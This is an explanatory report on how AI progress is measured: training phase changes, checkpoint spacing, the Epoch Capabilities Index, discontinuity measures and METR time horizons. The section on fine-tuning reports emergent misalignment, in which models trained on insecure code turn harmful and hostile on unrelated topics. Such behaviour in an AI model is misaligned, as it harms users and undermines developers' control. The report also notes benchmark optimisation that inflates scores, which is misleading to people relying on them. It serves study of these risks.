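But nobody could have used the progress measures to foresee the leap during training, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, says researchers usually work this way, analysing the completed mechanism and then going back to the earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the leap will come. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for continuous variables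 of this kind instead of asking whether a curve jumps, but it also says a good theory should predict when the jump happens. Nobody had such a theory for this network, even with a nearly complete account of how it works.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Language models go through a phase change early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and linked the change to a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first head in the circuit gives each token information about the one before it. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability that the same token will follow again. If the name "Dursleys" has already appeared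 in a story, the model becomes much better at predicting the rest of the name from its beginning. The rule also works on random sequences the model has never seen.

Induction heads should improve in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The difference was below 0.15 at first and rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same window in which induction heads formed. It then stayed at about 0.4, which means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

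The loss curve flattens throughout the run except at a small bump in this window, where it falls more steeply than just before or after. Most new skills are too narrow to visibly change the overall loss, but induction heads help predict repeated names and phrases, which are common in ordinary text. Some predictions got worse, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the loss went up because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

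The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong in small models. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and they show neither the bump nor much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models improved too and deeper ones improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, they had mainly evidence that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, based on only 15 checkpoints. They acknowledge that some broader change, such as learning to combine layers, may have produced both.

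*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an even sharper change in a small network with a simpler task. The network first chose at random between the two labels in its input, and then its accuracy jumped to 99.99%. The progress measure here is how much more a head attends to the right label than to the wrong one. It changed together with the loss, so it seems to give much less advance notice than the measures for grokking.

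### How the spacing of checkpoints changes the picture

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides an unusually full set of 154 checkpoints for each model: one at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens. If induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in these models too, they form between about step 1,190 and step 2,380. The closely spaced early checkpoints end at step 512, and only one later checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls within that range.

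The timing is probably about right. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) cites work that found induction heads and several other circuits appearing between 2 and 10 billion tokens in Pythia models of all sizes. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models, but tested accuracy on only some of the checkpoints to save computation. The tested checkpoints go from step 1,000 to step 3,000 and then continue every 10,000 steps, so they skip the window completely.

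| Checkpoints tested | Last one before the window | Number inside | First one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps (hypothetical) | 1,190 | 119 | 2,390 |
| All 154 Pythia checkpoints | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Van der Wal and colleagues' selection | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Every 10,000 steps (hypothetical) | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

With the first schedule, the formation of induction heads would look like a climb over more than a hundred points. With the last two, it would look like a jump, and the last one wouldn't show that the change came early in the first 10,000 steps. The choice of checkpoints can matter more than their number. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used just 18 Pythia checkpoints, but they included steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, so at least one fell in the middle of the change.

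Checkpoints in large runs are much farther apart. The K2 Team's regular saves were roughly 8 billion tokens apart, so if induction heads formed at the same point as in Olsson and colleagues' models, the whole change would have finished before the first save. The timing may well differ in such a large run, but most of the checkpoints the team kept are about twenty times as far apart as the regular saves and could easily miss a change of this length.

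The choice of axis has a similar effect. In the division example, the network learned the unseen entries between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, this period takes up the last sixth of the chart and looks like a late, sudden leap. On a linear axis it fills nine-tenths of the chart, and the memorising, which took less than 1,000 steps, looks instantaneous instead. For the Pythia models, the change looks more abrupt on a linear axis, where the window for induction heads takes up less than 1% of the chart, than on a logarithmic one, where it takes up about 6%.

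Whether an abrupt change is visible also depends on what is measured. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) followed a small model that learned to write one character at a time. The model's use of vocabulary changed at a distinct point early in training. This change was visible on a linear axis but not in the ordinary loss curves.

A change that happens gradually over 1,200 training steps looks sudden to a developer who tests every 10,000 steps, so rules on how often to test have to allow for that.

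### Many small jumps in a smooth total

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) explains mathematically, for a simplified network, how the total loss can fall smoothly even if single skills appear suddenly. The network has to learn a series of features, the p-th of which has strength p^−β. It learns the p-th feature suddenly, at a time proportional to p^β, and the loss then drops in proportion to the square of that feature's strength.

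If β = 1, the drops come at times 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, in suitable units, and their sizes are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The remaining loss is about 0.095 after time 10 and about 0.00995 after time 100. Ten times as much training leaves roughly a tenth of the loss, so the loss follows a smooth power law even though each improvement is a jump.

Something similar seems to happen in real language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and followed the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of text. The loss on a typical token stays high, drops within a limited period and then levels off. They describe this with an S-shaped curve:

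loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here Δ is the size of the drop, τ is when it happens and λ is how abrupt it is. The values of τ are spread out, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. Wang and colleagues could use this spread and one typical shape for the drop to reconstruct how fast the total loss falls. They also changed the training mixture to favour text whose tokens the model would learn in a chosen period, and the loss then fell 11% faster. This experiment is better support than the reconstruction because it shows that the timing information is useful for something other than fitting the original curve.

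Predicting one token can depend on several skills learned at different times, so even a single token's loss curve may not show clearly when each skill was learned. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divided the loss further. Each training step moves the weights in many directions at once, and their method, POLCA, estimates how much the movement in each direction changed the loss on each example. They tested it on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position but not by whether they required carrying a 1, and at most about half the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they used POLCA instead, 97% of the tokens in one group involved a carry.

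It is less certain how sudden these hidden changes are. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of the groups found with POLCA had a breakthrough after the total loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. But they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. Wang and colleagues' S-shaped curve can also be steep or shallow, depending on λ. Both papers make a good case that models learn different things at different times, but a weaker case that they learn each one abruptly.

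### Runs that differ only by chance

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Repeating a run with other seeds shows whether a change is typical or due to chance. Van der Wal and colleagues studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Nearly all the runs went through the same phases at about the same steps, and models of every size began to give non-random answers around step 1,000. Two runs of the largest model were exceptions, with spikes in their loss and unusual final accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that the loss on a given token fell at about the same time in three separate runs.

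For some skills, though, whether a model acquires them at all depends on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. There was also a real threshold at a much smaller size, since no one-layer model succeeded.

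Developers usually train one model at each size, which can make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose the chance of acquiring a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. The average over many runs at each size would rise evenly. With only one run at each size, there is a 54% chance that the results show a single jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the last three sizes.

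Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split on MMLU, where Du and colleagues had seen improvement start late. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all copies reached at least that level. The copies near zero hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Part of an apparently sudden gain in knowledge on such exams may therefore come from the model learning the answer format.

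### Phase changes in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour within a few dozen steps. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for this effect in GPT-4o and 12 open models. For the open models, they saved about eight checkpoints over some 40 steps and compared each with the same model fine-tuned on secure code. In one run, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 without becoming noticeably misaligned. After that, its alignment score fell sharply.

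Seven runs ended in misalignment. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, so a developer who tested along the way could have stopped in time and lost little. But the timing isn't dependable. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another, and three other models became misaligned with only one of two seeds. A checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the secure-code version wasn't statistically significant, so a slow decline could have begun before it was large enough to detect.

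Developers may be able to get early warning of an abrupt change without fully understanding the finished model. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites a study by Arnold and Lörch in which the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the training examples push on the weights, peaked well before the model's behaviour changed. Developers can record gradient size during training and could save and test more checkpoints when it peaks, although a peak doesn't show what is about to change.

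### From small networks to frontier models

Grokking in its original form is probably the least relevant of these changes to the pre-training of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). It occurs when a network trains repeatedly on a small set of examples. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the gap between training and test loss disappeared once there was enough data, although both still fell sharply. Large pre-training runs use trillions of tokens, so the model has far less opportunity to memorise everything first. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is closer to the original conditions. Grokking isn't limited to arithmetic, however. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it with images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*.

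Induction heads are a stronger case, since Olsson and colleagues saw the same change in models of many sizes. But results on small models can be falsely reassuring, because some changes occur only in larger ones. Biderman and colleagues report a phase change after step 65,000 in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. From then on, the models' accuracy depended on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text, a dependence largely absent in the smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

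These studies found sudden changes in one task, one mechanism or one kind of behaviour, but none found a sudden rise in general ability. A broad benchmark draws on many skills. If a model acquires them at different times, no single jump moves the average much, which may be why broad averages are fairly predictable. This is less reassuring for a narrow, dangerous task that depends on only a few skills, because one late change could produce most of the model's improvement on it.

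Checking these findings on frontier models would require checkpoints that outsiders rarely get. Kangaslahti and colleagues used models of 9 and 40 million parameters partly because their method needs very frequent checkpoints, and Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyze a single layer. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and showed that a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Without access to intermediate checkpoints, they couldn't see when in the run the misalignment had appeared.

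## From GPT-4 to GPT-6: reading progress from model releases

Without those checkpoints, most people follow AI progress through releases. Each release is one sample of a continuous process, and the gap in performance between one release and the next depends on both how fast the company improves its models and how long it waits. If a company's models improve by 14 points a year on some scale, yearly releases will differ by 14 points, but releases every seven weeks will differ by only about 2. Someone who looks only at the latest gap will think a company that releases more often is making less progress.

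### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Comparing models released several years apart requires a measure that stays useful for that long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one score. Its method, which comes from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

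As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the published scores.

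Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same one. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 80% on the easier and 20% on the harder. The formula places the model 14 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 14 points below the harder one's, so the benchmarks are 28 points apart. A weak model that scores 50% on the easier benchmark and a strong model that scores 50% on the harder one are then also 28 points apart, even if they have no benchmark in common.

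The formula also shows how steady improvement can look sudden on a single benchmark. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that is two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, when the index came out. Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, which can change the scores of old models. It also concedes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which can give their models higher scores than their capabilities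 warrant.

Epoch doesn't use release dates to fit its index, so the fit doesn't force scores to rise in a straight line over time. But the claim that a step from 100 to 110 equals one from 140 to 150 depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine which steps count as equal. That seems right, so any claim that progress has "doubled" on the index also depends partly on the formula.

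### GPT-5 as a step of 24 points or of 2.5

In Epoch AI's table from the summer of 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0. Read from the names alone, this is a step of 23.8 points. But OpenAI had released many other models in between:

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 2.61 |
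| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 7.84 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 4.39 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 |

GPT-5 came 58 days after o3-pro and scored 2.5 points higher. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate it would rise 2.2 points in 58 days, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. The gain is also too small to measure well, since the 90% interval for o3-pro (146.0 to 151.3) includes GPT-5's score.

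The largest gain in the table came with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It raised the index more than GPT-5 did.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Many people had expected GPT-5 to be as big a leap as GPT-4. A launch-day article, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), listed the models OpenAI had released between the two and described a "downshift in the pace of innovation from giant leaps to incremental gains". Wildeford's *GPT-5* found the model about level with Gemini and Grok on GPQA and no better than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI. Its gain on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, was in line with the trend. The post's full title calls the release "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". That fits the figures above, which show a gain of 2.5 points for someone who had used every new model and 24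 points for someone who had last tried GPT-4.

The launch also went badly. OpenAI made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning and added a router, a program that decides which version of the model answers each question. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts that the router failed immediately and that OpenAI had to give paying users their older models back. Some first impressions probably reflected the router more than the best model behind it.

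Commentators soon took GPT-5 as evidence that AI progress was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that expectations shaped this judgement. According to the article, GPT-3.5 had been useful mainly as a proof of concept, while companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley could build GPT-4 into their products. GPT-4 may therefore have felt like a leap partly because it was the first model good enough for such uses.

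Epoch AI compared the benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and found large gains in both cases. This shows that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence that the two steps were the same size, because Epoch used the benchmarks people cared about in each period. People usually care about a benchmark while models still have room to improve on it, so large gains are likely in any period.

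The index is better evidence against the claim of a downshift. The best score rose by only 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5. Each step felt smaller because new models came out more often.

Epoch AI estimates the overall change at about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration could come from the measurement, since people choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind. We can't use the index to rule this out, because it contains only benchmark scores.

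### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, developed a way to measure how abrupt a technological advance is. The calculation, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In their example, a technology stood at 600 units and had been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. This makes the measure suitable for model releases, because a company can't create a discontinuity just by waiting.

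The earlier rate is the average between a starting point and the last point before the jump. The researchers choose the starting point by judgement, and their choice matters a great deal for AI. The table below applies the measure to the best models from any company. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167.

| Step | Points gained | Days between | Earlier rate per year | Discontinuity |
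|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, ignoring all models between | 23.8 | 877 | 8 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini | 6.6 | 84 | 3.0 | 2 years |
| o3-pro to GPT-5 | 2.5 | 58 | 14.6 | 4 days |
| Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra | 4.5 | 86 | 14.9 | 25 days |

The results for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are indistinguishable from zero, because one ECI point corresponds to about 25 days and the intervals are several points wide. The result for o1-mini is larger, but it falls from two years to seven months if the rate is 8 points a year instead of 3.0. The best score changed more abruptly when reasoning models arrived than at any other time since GPT-4, and it then improved faster than before.

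AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress and large if it represents at least a hundred. Nothing in the table meets either threshold, but these thresholds suit slower technologies. If a company had gone from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Pro overnight, the 30-point jump would have been a discontinuity of about two years. Hardly anyone would call that gradual, and no safety team could prepare for it. For AI, a threshold of six months or a year would be more informative.

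Discontinuities above AI Impacts' cutoffs have occurred elsewhere. *I. The search for discontinuities* examines 37 technological trends and finds ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that brought between ten and a hundred years. These counts are weak evidence of how common such jumps are, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain them.

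### One company's models or everyone's

A company that has fallen behind can make a large step just by catching up. Epoch's scores show how much this matters:

| Release | Gain over the company's own best | Gain over the best from any company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

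Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days after Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.8. Judged by Anthropic's models alone, that is four months of progress in 12 days. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored nearly as high in April, so Fable 5 raised the overall record only slightly.

Even the 4.5 points for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, because they are measured against Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra. On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra 6 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but level with Fable 5.1. By that measure, Astra was a clear improvement for OpenAI but didn't raise the best available score.

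Pooling releases from different companies adds samples, which makes the record smoother. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. In many of these changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. In Epoch's summer table, the lead passed between companies only nine times.

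Pooling models from different companies can hide an acceleration at one of them. METR studied Anthropic's progress in the autumn of 2026 and found that its pace had nearly doubled. Globaia reports that adding other companies' models reduced the speed-up to 1.4 times. This lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and catching up, but it is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Pooling is therefore better for tracking what AI can do in general, but anyone measuring one company's pace also has to look at that company's models separately.

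### ARC-AGI-3 on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI agent learns to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra raised the best score to 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the test's release.

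The ECI formula helps show how much of this a steady rise in general capability would explain. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155.0, Opus 5 has 161.6 and Astra has 167. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the 6.6-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 would have raised the score from 0.5% to only about 2%. The 5.4-point gain from Opus 5 to Astra would have raised it from 30% to about 57%, which is close to what happened.

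Ordinary progress on a fairly steep test could therefore explain the second half of the climb, but the first half was much faster. The slope may be steeper at the bottom of the scale, or models may have improved faster at this kind of task than in general. Developers can also train on similar tasks once a benchmark is public. Three scores aren't enough to choose between these explanations.

On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the model. This differs from the 62.7% score because ARC Prize used a different harness, the software that feeds the model its task, manages its memory and lets it act. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The 99.9% came from a Provider Adapter harness with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9% score.

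The rise from 0.50% in March to 99.9% is even more dramatic, but it combines the effects of newer models and a better harness. The harness added 37 percentage points without any change to the model's weights. Newer models raised the success rate from 0.5% to 62.7%, which increased the odds of success about 330-fold. The harness then raised the rate to 99.9%, which increased the odds about 590-fold. These ratios are rough because scores so close to 0% or 100% are imprecise, but they suggest that better software around the model can matter as much as half a year of new models.

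The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models, and ARC Prize treats it that way, but it understates what Astra can do. The 99.9% score is more informative about Astra's ability because it shows how much the standard test failed to elicit, though it would be misleading in a comparison with earlier models.

### Models that exist before their release

A release date records when outsiders got a model, which can be months after the company had it. This delay doesn't affect the measured rate of progress if it is the same for every model, but it distorts the rate if it varies. Suppose a company finishes two models 180 days apart and the later one scores 7 points higher, a rate of about 14 points a year. If the company releases the earlier model after 30 days and the later one after 120, the releases are 270 days apart and the rate appears to be about 9.5 points a year.

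METR was able to study Anthropic's progress using more than release dates. From August to October 2026, its researchers examined internal data, interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models under the codenames METR received. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

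The next large public release came on 9 November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi identifies it as a variant of Model 3. It therefore reached the public about six to fourteen weeks after its training ended, by which time Anthropic had finished training Model 4. Globaia, using Epoch's data, gives Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174, the highest so far. This score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 167, because Epoch has refitted the index since the summer. GPT-4's score fell from 126 to 122, a bigger change than GPT-5's whole gain over o3-pro.

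METR estimated that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models that weren't yet public.

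The internal models also affect whether the change looks like a single jump or a gradual one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says the public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, but that the internal models rule this out. Norman, Landes and Waterman, whom Globaia cites, disagree and argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data just as well as a process in which each improvement speeds up the next. They estimate the real acceleration at 1.2 to 1.5 times if the jump came from one larger training run.

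More samples would help settle this, as would the data METR has already seen. METR considers the speed-up very uncertain and gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for its overall estimate. It also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

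## METR's time horizon: a graded measure built from pass-or-fail tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured in the time a skilled human needs, which is easier for most people to understand than an index score of 167. Each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail, but the horizon can take any value. It has risen from two seconds for GPT-2 to many hours for the models of 2026.

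### How METR turns passes and fails into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds. One of these is to pick out the shell script (a file of typed commands) from four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it.

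METR first timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human time.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times. Some tasks are pass-or-fail, while others produce a continuous score, which METR converts to a pass or a fail using a cutoff set at human performance. This counts near misses as failures, as exact-match scoring does, but it doesn't seem to distort the trend much. OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend even when Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores.

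The last step is to fit a curve of success against task length for each model:

success rate = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

This is the same S-shaped formula that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, but METR bases each task's difficulty on human completion times instead of estimating it from the models' scores. Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two count as much as the step from one hour to two.

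Pass-or-fail results can produce a gradual measure because the tasks vary so much in difficulty. If a slightly better model passes three tasks that its predecessor always failed, its scores on those three jump from 0 to 1, but the curve fitted to all 170 tasks moves only a little.

### What a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes means

On the original tasks, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. Solving the formula for the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p gives

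p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With p = 0.8 this becomes 27 = 289 · (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.58. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.58 × ln 2, or about 0.4, which cuts the odds by a third.

| Task length | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours | 53% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 6 hours | 47% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

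The fitted success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. It is 53% a little before the horizon, 47% a little after it, and still about a third on a 16-hour task. A headline such as "AI can now do five-hour tasks" wrongly suggests a sharp limit.

Doubling the time horizon is a much smaller change than it sounds. If a model with this slope β doubles its horizon, its success rate on any given task rises by at most ten percentage points, for example from 50% to 60% on a task of 4 hours 49 minutes.

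A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may be reliable on some tasks of that length and useless on others. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a "five-hour task" may take a model much less than five hours.

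### How much the curve matters

The fitted 33% on 16-hour tasks is based on very few results, since only 14 of the original tasks took eight hours or more. Another curve would give a very different figure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's success rate has a half-life, meaning that it halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This would happen if the agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. On that assumption, Opus 4.5's success rate would halve with every additional 4 hours 49 minutes. It would then complete only 10% of 16-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes instead of 27.

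METR's formula fits short and long tasks with a single slope, so failures on very easy tasks can change the estimate for very hard ones. In a statistical note, METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better than the model's real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could start higher and fall more steeply, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

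Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model failed every task that took people two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. METR had so few tasks in that range that the failures may reflect the particular tasks it had more than a real limit at two hours.

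For recent models, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The headline 50% figure is therefore probably somewhat high for the strongest models, and the 80% figure is probably low.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks of each length are for AI, using results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

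This may have made progress look unusually fast for a while. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose about twelvefold in the nine months from GPT-4o (5 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), then a little over fivefold in the next nine months, to Opus 4.5. Some of the twelvefold rise came in the range of task lengths where longer tasks were barely harder.

### Three doubling times from one set of results

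Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025 doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this rate more than any single horizon, because if the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long but the rate of growth hardly changes.

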